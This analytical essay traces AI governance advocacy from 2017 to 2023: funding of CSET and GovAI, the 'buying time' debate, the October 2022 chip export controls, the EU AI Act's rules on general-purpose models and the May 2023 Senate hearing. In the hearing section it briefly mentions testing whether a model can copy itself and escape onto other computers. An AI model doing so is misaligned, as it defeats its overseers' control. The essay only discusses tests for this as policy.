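| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
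| 2020 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 37 | 22 |

Most recipients are universities, think tanks, research groups and individual scholars. The clearest exceptions are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns and litigates, and the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned against autonomous weapons. The list doesn't describe what recipients did with the money, so it cannot show how much advocacy the money funded.

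A count of grants also obscures the largest decision, which was to fund Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), the funder gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. The three grants total $101.92 million, which is consistent with CSET's announcement of more than $100 million.

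Two grants to GovAI together came to about a thirty-fourth of what CSET received. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* (2020) records $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, and a later grant from Open Philanthropy provided $2,537,600 over two years for research and a "talent pipeline". Smaller sums went to careers and planning. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship 2022* (2022) records $239,061 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and the Center for a New American Security received $24,350 to explore possible projects.

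The funder's largest investment was therefore in people who would brief officials in Washington and offer them practical policy options, rather than in philosophy. But CSET's work covered much more than extreme risks from AI. The grants paid for access and expertise, and they left open who would push for specific measures against those risks.

### "Buying time" in November 2022

By late 2022 some people wanted a large shift towards outreach. On 5 November, 25 days before ChatGPT's release, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed that more alignment researchers, who do technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should work on "buying time", meaning efforts to delay dangerous AI. They estimated that about 20% of these researchers did so and recommended raising the share to between 40% and 60%.

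They mainly argued that delaying very advanced AI by a year would give every alignment researcher another year to work, including the few exceptional ones. Someone of average ability might therefore achieve more by helping to delay AI than by doing research. They roughly estimated that an hour spent on delaying AI would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research. An extra year would be worth the most just before very advanced AI arrived, because researchers would then understand the systems better and could use AI assistants.

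They wanted more conferences and conversations with AI companies, tests that could persuade a company to delay a model, and experiments that made abstract worries concrete. They said little about government, and acknowledged having even less experience with measures involving it than with the governance community. So even an appeal to move half of a research field into persuasion, made less than four weeks before ChatGPT's release, was aimed mostly at companies.

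Akash Wasil also posted the piece on the EA Forum, where a commenter called Linch estimated that an average person would be 100 times less effective at slowing AI capabilities researchers than at helping alignment researchers, assuming there were about 30,000 of the former and 300 of the latter. This differs from the piece's own estimate by a factor of at least 150, and neither was based on data. Linch's estimate is least convincing for rules, because a law or a company policy can slow thousands of people at once.

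The most detailed objection under the original post came from a user called habryka, who wrote that if more people followed the advice of Larsen and colleagues, it would "make the world a lot worse". He argued that people seeking political influence would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and that a community organised around advocacy would stop thinking clearly. Warnings about powerful AI might attract people who wanted to help build it. Badly informed concern could also produce bad rules, as habryka thought had happened with nuclear power. He still counted buying time among the best things he could do himself, but the idea of a movement of 10,000 people attempting it frightened him.

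A researcher at an AI company gave some evidence for this worry. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and thought only two had done so without clear flaws. But he judged the answers himself, and a case that doesn't satisfy a specialist may still be good enough for a legislator. Another commenter agreed that inexperienced people could do damage but said that everyone has to start somewhere. If a community avoids outreach because its members would do it badly, they get no practice and will be no better at it when a policy window opens.

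### Why there was so little advocacy

Flynn's post was probably not the main cause. Dafoe first drafted the agenda in July 2017, two months before the post, and Open Philanthropy had been making grants related to AI governance since 2015. The post did circulate, and 80,000 Hours linked to it alongside its interview with Dafoe, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. But Flynn was reporting a view that influential people already held. Dafoe thanks Flynn, Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in his agenda, and Karnofsky had commented on Flynn's draft. Little would have changed without the post, because the same small circle would still have run the research group and advised the funder.

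The view itself mattered much more, because it guided funding. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET, it expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent. It still listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might attract "premature regulatory attention", and was reassured that CSET shared its caution. This is the most direct evidence of restraint from these years, because the funder recorded its concern while making its largest grant in the field. Critics can fairly say that such caution suppressed advocacy, but they cannot neatly separate the funder's caution from the advice.

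The shortage of suitable people was a separate limit. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and that far fewer had the skills for AI governance. He said that for years he had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as he wanted. If GovAI had moved a third of its core team into lobbying in 2020, it would have gained three lobbyists. But a funder can hire outside its own circle, as Open Philanthropy did on a large scale at CSET. A funder with $55 million can pay for professional lobbyists who aren't longtermists, but it has to know what they should ask for, so uncertainty about policy made the shortage of people much harder to overcome.

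Neither GovAI's report nor the grant list separates lobbying from research, so they cannot be used to count the people who worked on advocacy. The staff count that critics published in 2025 covers a later period, when the field was larger.

Legal limits only partly explain why funders favoured research over advocacy. Many American charities choose a spending test that lets them devote to lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity spending $2 million could therefore put $250,000 into lobbying, enough for a small team. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, but wealthy donors who give up the tax deduction can support other non-profit organisations that lobby without a fixed cap. The rules made advocacy more awkward and more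 expensive for a cautious funder, but charities were still free to publish balanced analyses of possible laws.

Officials were also interested in AI. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, and Dafoe reported that governments were asking for guidance. Matheny said in Georgetown University's announcement of CSET, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*, that demand for policy analysis had outgrown supply. Both men had reasons to stress the demand for their own work, and much of the official interest concerned military strength and competition with China. In 2020 Muehlhauser thought that the extreme risks lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon. He may have been right, but few people had proposed a specific measure against those risks to officials, so the officials' silence is weak evidence that they would have refused one.

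## 2019 to 2022: proposals and laws that did not wait

Some people, including Flynn, did take specific proposals to companies and governments before ChatGPT. By April 2020 he was working at CSET, and that month he co-authored two reports. One recommended ways for AI developers to back up their promises, and the other proposed keeping advanced chipmaking tools out of China. Legislators outside the long-term-risk community had introduced a bill in the US Congress in 2019, and the European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021. The results of these efforts are the best available test of the fear that early action would lock in mistakes.

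### Requests for evidence and expertise

By 2020 many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no way to check whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make developers' claims specific enough to test against evidence. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and has 59 authors, including Dafoe and people from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks.

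The paper makes ten recommendations. Developers should run red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and pay outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws. They should share information about incidents, and at least one laboratory should measure the computing power used by a single project in great detail. Only one recommendation is addressed mainly to government, which should fund computing power so that academics can check industry's claims. Many of the steps are exploratory, such as a task force to study how to pay for independent audits. The paper gave legislators nothing to enact, but little in it would have been hard to undo.

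The report was general, but within 16 months some of its ideas had become proposed legal text. In August 2021 six researchers, most of them at Cambridge, asked the European Commission to add a sentence to the draft AI Act's article on cybersecurity (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). The sentence listed red-teaming, bounties, hardware security, threat modelling and adversarial testing, and the researchers referred the Commission to the 2020 report for the reasons. The final Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but many other people had recommended it by then, so the submission may have made no difference.

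That same month, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build permanent teams to measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. Whittlestone and Clark used facial recognition as an example. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST had tested more than a hundred systems and found that many worked less well for some groups than for others. They wanted governments to run tests like this continuously. They also suggested monitoring where developers use large amounts of computing power, as an early sign of who is likely to build highly capable systems.

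They listed eight pilot projects but no budget or statute, and planned to talk to policymakers before recommending anything more detailed. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". ChatGPT appeared 15 months later, and they were right at least about the surprise.

Their proposal was easier to accept because governments would test only what an ordinary customer could buy, and would not seek access to companies' internal work. This limit also suited Clark's employer, the AI developer Anthropic. It makes the scheme much less useful against extreme risks, because a company may have a dangerous model for months before any customer sees it. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks for considerably more, including mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protection for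 whistleblowers. Governments have since set up institutes that test some models before release, beginning with the UK AI Safety Institute, but five years after the 2021 paper, later papers are still arguing for basic visibility into AI development.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wrote *Future Proof* for the British government in June 2021. The report covered extreme risks in general, and on AI it recommended bringing more technical experts into government, tracking progress in the field, and keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That September the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and in 2022 Britain, France and the United States publicly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The timing suggests the think tank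 may have influenced both statements, but doesn't prove it. Neither statement created a duty for any AI company.

All these proposals were meant to provide information or expertise, or to encourage voluntary steps by companies. If one had turned out badly, a government could have closed the team or ended the pilot. Fear of lock-in is therefore a poor reason to have held back such proposals, and making them does not seem to have done any harm.

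### A bill without a majority, principles without force

The larger field had a bill ready before any of these reports appeared. In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to make companies check their automated decision systems for inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, and correct any problems they found. It would have covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people or devices. The sponsors introduced a more detailed version in February 2022, but Congress passed neither version.

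The bill had definitions, a responsible agency and sponsors in both chambers, but it still failed. Its failure supports the view that political backing was scarcer than ideas, at least in Washington. It is weaker evidence about bills on extreme risks, which might have attracted different supporters and opponents.

On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Its five principles are that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when a system affects them, and access to a human alternative. The document was not binding. Three days later the same administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, with immediate legal effect. The Commerce Department already had broad power over exports, but Congress would have had to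 pass a law to create new general duties on automated decisions. The administration also justified the chip rule on national security grounds, which had support in both parties.

### From a chip paper to the October 2022 export controls

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) sets out the reasoning behind the chip controls. Manufacturing equipment can account for 80% of the cost of building a chip factory, and companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held more than 90% of the market for that equipment. China produced about 2%. If the three countries refused to sell the equipment, China could not build or maintain advanced factories and would have to go on importing advanced chips. Exporters could then turn away particular buyers, such as the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, and sell to everyone else.

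Khan and Flynn estimated that such controls would cut Chinese firms' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Adjusted for chip quality, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The three countries already required licences for the most important machines but usually granted them, so the main step was to start refusing them, which needed no new statute.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET brief published in January 2021, turned the argument into eight policy options for officials, from controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to controls on cloud computing. Khan also estimated which firms would lose revenue and discussed how China might respond. He recommended that governments deny licences for the key equipment by default. But he advised them to broadly permit chip sales to China for peaceful, commercial uses, and to avoid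 acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

Several people from CSET then joined the Biden administration, which would decide on export controls. Khan went to the National Security Council in April 2021, where Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, led the work on technology. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022. In June 2021 a White House review of supply chains recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Global Compliance News' *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021). The Commerce Department issued its export control rule on 7 October 2022, thirty months after Khan and Flynn's paper.

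*Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a press investigation, reports that several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with making the strategy happen. It also notes that scholars who enter government rarely see their ideas adopted so quickly. The link is unusually well documented, but it does not show that the controls depended on CSET. Before Khan and Flynn wrote, the Dutch government had already declined to renew a licence for exporting the most advanced lithography machine to China, and the first Trump administration had restricted chip supplies to Huawei. The evidence is weaker for CSET's claim to have influenced the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. CSET quotes an article in which its own director credited a few of its analysts with helping to change how people saw the problem.

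The rule was broader than Khan and Flynn had advised. It barred anyone from supplying leading-edge graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, to any person or company in China (CNAS, 2022). It also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Khan and Flynn had wanted sales to civilian buyers to continue so that Chinese factories would not win their business. They had also wanted the United States to act together with the Netherlands and Japan, but those two countries did not tighten their own equipment rules until 2023.

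People still disagree about whether the rule did good. Supporters say it gave the United States influence over who can train frontier models, because training them takes large numbers of advanced chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the controls "a genuine landmark" in relations between the two countries. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes layered restrictions on the chips, on the machinery and software for making them, and on the components for building that machinery. Officials could also close gaps in the controls, as the department did in October 2023 after Nvidia designed chips that fell just inside the limits.

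The case against the controls is that they can be evaded and encourage China to do without American technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes smuggling through Malaysia and an open trade in restricted chips in Shenzhen, but considers China's drive for self-sufficiency the more important response. Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the rule, later called export controls "speed bumps".

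That drive was under way long before the rule. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. The rule gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without it. Khan and Flynn had also expected China to be able to reach 7 nanometres without the most advanced lithography machines, but to get no further for the foreseeable future. The 7-nanometre processor that appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, which critics often cite as proof that the rule failed, was consistent with that forecast.

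The controls are the hardest case for anyone who thinks early action was safe. A critic can argue that a rule Flynn helped inspire raised the likelihood of the kind of arms race he had warned about in 2017. A defender can reply that the rivalry already existed, and that China's dependence on foreign chips gives the United States leverage. The rule has been easy to change. Officials tightened it within a year, and in 2025 the second Trump administration let Nvidia sell some weaker chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. But a Chinese chip industry built in response would be much harder to reverse, so even a flexible rule can cause lock-in through how other countries react.

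### The EU AI Act: a draft built around uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and attached strict duties to "high-risk" ones, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan. Annex III listed eight areas of high-risk use. A company that put a high-risk system on the market would have to manage its risks, keep technical records and show that the system met the Act's requirements.

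This design fits a program with one purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, described applying it to general-purpose systems as fitting a square peg into a round hole. A language model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. Under the April 2021 draft, a small company that adapted such a model for hiring could have carried all the duties and the model's developer none.

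Researchers spotted the gap within months. In their August 2021 submission, Clarke and colleagues warned that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 would create loopholes, because it was unclear whether the developer or the company adapting the system had to comply. They urged the Commission to address this before such systems dominated the market. To make the law easier to update, they also proposed specific changes that would have let the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight areas and require new entries in the public database, such as the computing power used in training.

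The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was worried about extreme risks, had sent its own comments six days earlier. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, it expected future systems to be more general than GPT-3 and asked for an assessment of all their uses. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, put general-purpose systems first.

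The first correction by governments made little difference. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate EU laws, proposed a new Article 52a. It mainly provided that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the developer under the Act. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) objected that this still left the harms from such systems unaddressed. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk for FLI, so their piece was also a small collaboration between the larger field and the long-term-risk community.

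The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had legal text ready a month before that article. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) contains a definition of general-purpose AI and three new articles on developers' duties. To explain the definition, FLI imagined one image system that detects skin cancer and another that finds potholes. A system that can do both has two distinct purposes, and a general-purpose system has many more, some of them unintended. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already proposed a version of this approach in a draft opinion.

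FLI argued that leaving developers out of these articles would burden small European firms for the benefit of large American and Chinese ones, and pointed to anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data. This case did not rest on human extinction, and it appealed to people who had little interest in superintelligence. On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT, ten civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on developers in a letter that FLI published (described in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). In this case, members of the long-term-risk community had a direction, legal text and allies before the policy window opened.

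### The rewriting of 2022 and 2023

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It extended some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out later how those duties would apply. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build on.

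Support came from well beyond the long-term-risk community. In April 2023 AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, helped lead a brief with more than 50 signatories (*GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*). Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on superintelligence, co-wrote it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for a stronger Act from a similar starting point. Brakel and Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (2023) argued that the rules had to cover more than systems like ChatGPT. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed using compute thresholds to pick out frontier models for especially strict requirements.

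The outcome was still uncertain in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act became law in 2024. It puts basic duties on most developers of general-purpose models and adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The table compares the Act with FLI's draft.

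| FLI's draft, May 2022 | The Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All developers assess foreseeable misuse and new risks | Only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks |
| All developers meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity duties apply to models with systemic risk |
| Developers give safety information to users and others in the supply chain | Most developers give technical information to companies that build on their models |
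| An independent body takes part in an assessment before sale | The Act requires no independent assessment before sale |
| Developers register their systems in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |

FLI won the principle that developers have duties of their own, but not the independent check, arguably its most demanding request. Clarke and colleagues also got only part of what they asked for. The Commission can still add high-risk uses only within the areas listed in Annex III, but it must review the list every year, and developers of general-purpose models must record the computing power used in training. Many other groups also lobbied on the Act, so a match between a request and the final text is only weak evidence of influence.

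The Act presumes that a model has capabilities high enough to create systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. GPT-3, the system that worried researchers in 2021, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

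6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a thirtieth of the threshold. If legislators had written a number into the law in 2021 to catch the largest models of the day, it would soon have covered many models that were no longer remarkable. This favours waiting on the number, but not on the duties it triggers, and the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without passing a new law.

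The term "systemic risk" remains vague. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law, as a flexible and uncertain legal category, rather than resolving it. Companies may struggle to know what the category requires of them. But the models were changing so fast that a precise definition written in 2023 could have gone out of date as quickly as a fixed number.

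### Error or vehicle?

The Act is arguably a case of lock-in. Legislators kept the use-based structure of the first draft and added the rules on models in a separate chapter, late and under pressure. If they had started in 2023, they might have built the whole law around developers and required more of them.

But starting in 2023 would have delayed the law. The Act took 38 months from the Commission's proposal to final adoption in June 2024. If the Commission had first proposed a law in January 2023, at the same pace it would have been adopted in March 2026. Urgency might have shortened the process, though France, Germany and Italy would have had another chance to block the rules on models. Because a bill was already before the legislature, negotiators could agree on binding duties for frontier developers about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

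This correction depended partly on luck. If the EU had moved faster and adopted the Slovenian text in early 2022, the law would have been in force with the gap when ChatGPT arrived, and closing it would have required an amending law. The episode is therefore good evidence that an early draft is easy to correct, but weaker evidence about early laws. It also helped that people who had studied the draft since 2021 could propose changes.

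The EU also postponed parts of the finished law before they applied. Most duties on high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties derive from the original 2021 design. Legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later, and these began to apply in August 2025. The 2024 text gave the Commission power to fine the developers of these models from 2 August 2026.

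Europe's legislators thus changed a central part of the law within about two years of adopting it. That is reassuring for anyone who feared in 2017 that a mistake would be permanent, but less so for people who spent years getting protections into the Act, because legislators can postpone those protections just as quickly as they can correct a mistake.

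## November 2022 to August 2023: what the field offered when governments asked

By spring 2023, officials in Washington and London were asking outsiders what rules AI needed, and negotiators in Brussels were rewriting the AI Act. Most of what the long-term-risk community published in reply appeared between late March and early July, about four to seven months after ChatGPT's release. These publications contained many ideas, but almost none specified an agency, a legal power or a clause that a legislator could use.

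### A private survey and a public letter

Open Philanthropy had paid Rethink Priorities, a think tank, to find out what people in the community wanted. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from late 2022, asked respondents how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what their "theory of victory" was, their main plan for how humanity could develop advanced AI with good long-run results.

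Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023 but left the ratings out of the public post. Readers had to request access to an online folder and accept a policy on sharing its contents. From the post alone, an official could not tell which goals had support or how far the respondents disagreed. In July, a comment on the survey explained that anyone with the link could now open the folder. One of the researchers had changed his mind about the risks and benefits of sharing, and the folder had reached its limit on the number of people with individual access.

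Wider circulation might not have helped legislators much, because the researchers had defined an intermediate goal as something less specific than a particular intervention. One of their examples, from global development, was improving literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Even if every respondent had favoured the same ten goals, the community would have had a direction, but someone would still have had to turn each goal into a policy measure.

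FLI made a much more public request on 22 March. In an open letter, it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter attracted thousands of signatures and extensive press coverage. As law, the proposal had an obvious gap, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4 and a regulator would have had no public figure to measure other systems against.

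Three weeks later FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which made seven recommendations to governments: outside audits and certification, controls on access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaks of models, more money for safety research, and standards for labelling AI-generated content. The paper was far closer to a programme than the letter had been, but it left others to draft the bills.

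### April: twelve ideas and a threshold in dollars

In mid-April the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. China unveiled strict draft rules for generative AI the same day (Meyer, 2023, *The U.S. government would like to know...*), so it already had a text to consult on while the US was still gathering suggestions.

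Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published his own suggestions on 17 April in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). He wrote that "much has changed" since his doubts in 2021, and that many people had been asking him for ideas of this kind. The table lists all twelve.

| Idea | Most specific detail offered |
|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Could apply above the compute that $1 billion buys "today" |
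| Security features on advanced chips | Software updates could add some features to chips already in use |
| Tracking of chips, and licences for large clusters | Could reuse the chip threshold from the October 2022 export controls |
| Licences to develop frontier models | None |
| Information security rules | Should cover computers, buildings and staff, including during training |
| Safety testing | An independent auditor should do part of it |
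| Money for research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Vague terms could end up speeding capabilities |
| Money for research on defensive information security | Should help to limit the spread of dangerous models |
| An antitrust exemption | Should cover only cooperation on safety and security |
| Reports of AI incidents | A regulator could keep many of them confidential, with aviation as one model |
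| Clearer liability for developers | Should cover actions that models take and careless security |
| Rapid shutdown of large clusters | A power switch not connected to any network |

Muehlhauser specified no agency or statute for any of the twelve ideas, and gave an example threshold for two. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use, though experts had begun to draft details for most. He also warned that further analysis might show some to be harmful. He was writing for himself, not for Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he was an unpaid board member of Anthropic, which such rules would have covered.

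The $1 billion threshold shows how much work remained. Suppose that a developer rents Nvidia A100 chips at $2 an hour each, and that each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A billion dollars pays for 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹² chip-seconds, and so for

(1.8 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is roughly ten times what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, so the rule would have covered no model then on the market. If the chips cost $1 an hour, the threshold doubles. A drafter could fix this in an afternoon by stating the threshold in FLOP. Deciding who issues a licence, what an applicant has to prove and who hears an appeal takes much longer, and the list contains nothing on those points.

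In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained why he had left out federal subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured them, but he now weakly expected them to do harm because they might bring advanced AI sooner. He thought more analysis could change his mind again. Defenders of the 2017 advice can point to this reversal. If the community had campaigned for subsidies in 2021, one of its most influential members would have regretted it by 2023. Muehlhauser also left out new global institutions because he had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective.

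The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), and attacked parts of it. He thought security features on chips looked like a plan for a surveillance society, at least for computers. He asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban open-source models, and complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals. These objections were foreseeable, and a community that had published the same list in 2019 would have had four years to answer them. This is the advantage of going public early that klevanoff had described to Flynn.

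### 16 May: a senator asks for specifics

The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law opened a series of hearings on AI on 16 May. It heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the AI industry. The senators were unusually open to advice, as the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress had missed its chance with social media and should not do the same with AI.

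Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy interrupted to ask what she meant, who would do the governing and which rules she had in mind. In response, she proposed that companies disclose their training data and how their models perform, and carry out impact assessments. She also wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses, and cited the EU's plan to ban some uses outright.

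Kennedy told Marcus, "Please don't just use concepts. I'm looking for specificity," and Marcus proposed three measures. The first was a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. The second was an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and the third was public money for research on making AI trustworthy. Kennedy called the first "a good one", though he was not sure he agreed with it.

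Altman asked for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check compliance.

Altman and Marcus were more specific than Montgomery, but they still gave little detail to anyone drafting legislation. Senator Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and asked which existing agency it would resemble. Altman replied that he wanted licences for far more powerful future systems, not for current ones. Marcus leaned towards the FDA but said he was no expert on the question. He had told another senator earlier that he had moved towards policy only in recent months. Other people had studied these questions for years,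 but none of them testified at the hearing.

FLI did send the subcommittee a memorandum, dated the day before the hearing, which takes up three pages of the printed record. A report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group from the larger field, takes up more than 1,200. These page counts don't measure influence, but they give some idea of how much a senator's staff had to read, and how useful a friendly witness would have been to explain a proposal aloud.

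The community's ideas did reach the senators through Altman, whose three measures resemble three of Muehlhauser's. But he ran a company that might find licences easier to obtain than a smaller rival would, and critics could dismiss the whole approach as a large firm's attempt to keep others out. PBS's *Watch live* reported that IBM's Montgomery disagreed with Altman and Marcus and asked for "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses. She told the senators not to let the creation of an agency delay rules for present risks. Senator Chris Coons answered that the existing agencies lacked the staff and the legal powers.

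Several senators were ready to do more than the witnesses had worked out in detail. Pillsbury, a law firm, names Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. But probably few of them had extinction in mind. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare" was unemployment. Supporters of a bill aimed at extreme risks would still have had to persuade senators like him to vote for it.

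### A list of tests that nobody had

At the hearing, Altman promised to send Kennedy more information about the tests. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers of 22 June, Altman (2023) enclosed the report OpenAI had published with GPT-4 in response to a request for a list of the company's dangerous-capability evaluations. Kennedy had also asked for a list of the specific tests a model must pass before release, but Altman described a process instead. OpenAI sent models likely to have much greater or newer abilities to a safety board, and gave models similar to earlier ones a lighter review. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse. At other times, staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had settled enough to go ahead.

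He also wrote that designing a licensing system still involved many open questions, including "precisely how to define such models". So five weeks after he had recommended licences to the Senate, he could not say exactly who would need one. The gap was therefore partly technical, because the leading developer did not have a pass mark and more lobbyists in Washington could not have supplied one.

In May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey asking experts whether companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence should adopt each of 50 practices. GovAI, where they worked, sent the survey to 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, and 51 (55%) replied. According to GovAI's *New Survey*, all but one of the practices had majority support. Five had 98% agreement: risk assessments before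 release, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, limits on how people may use a model, and red-teaming.

The survey is good evidence that experts agreed on a general direction, at least on what companies should do, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. GovAI chose whom to invite, 41 of them did not answer, and it is easy to agree that companies should assess risks when the survey does not specify how thoroughly or at what cost. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the substance of standards and regulations remained open. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives some reassurance about the direction. It surveyed a broader group of 76 experts, including specialists in infrastructure, elections, weapons and discrimination, about 27 measures. Outside audits and risk assessments before release again ranked near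 the top, along with reports of safety incidents.

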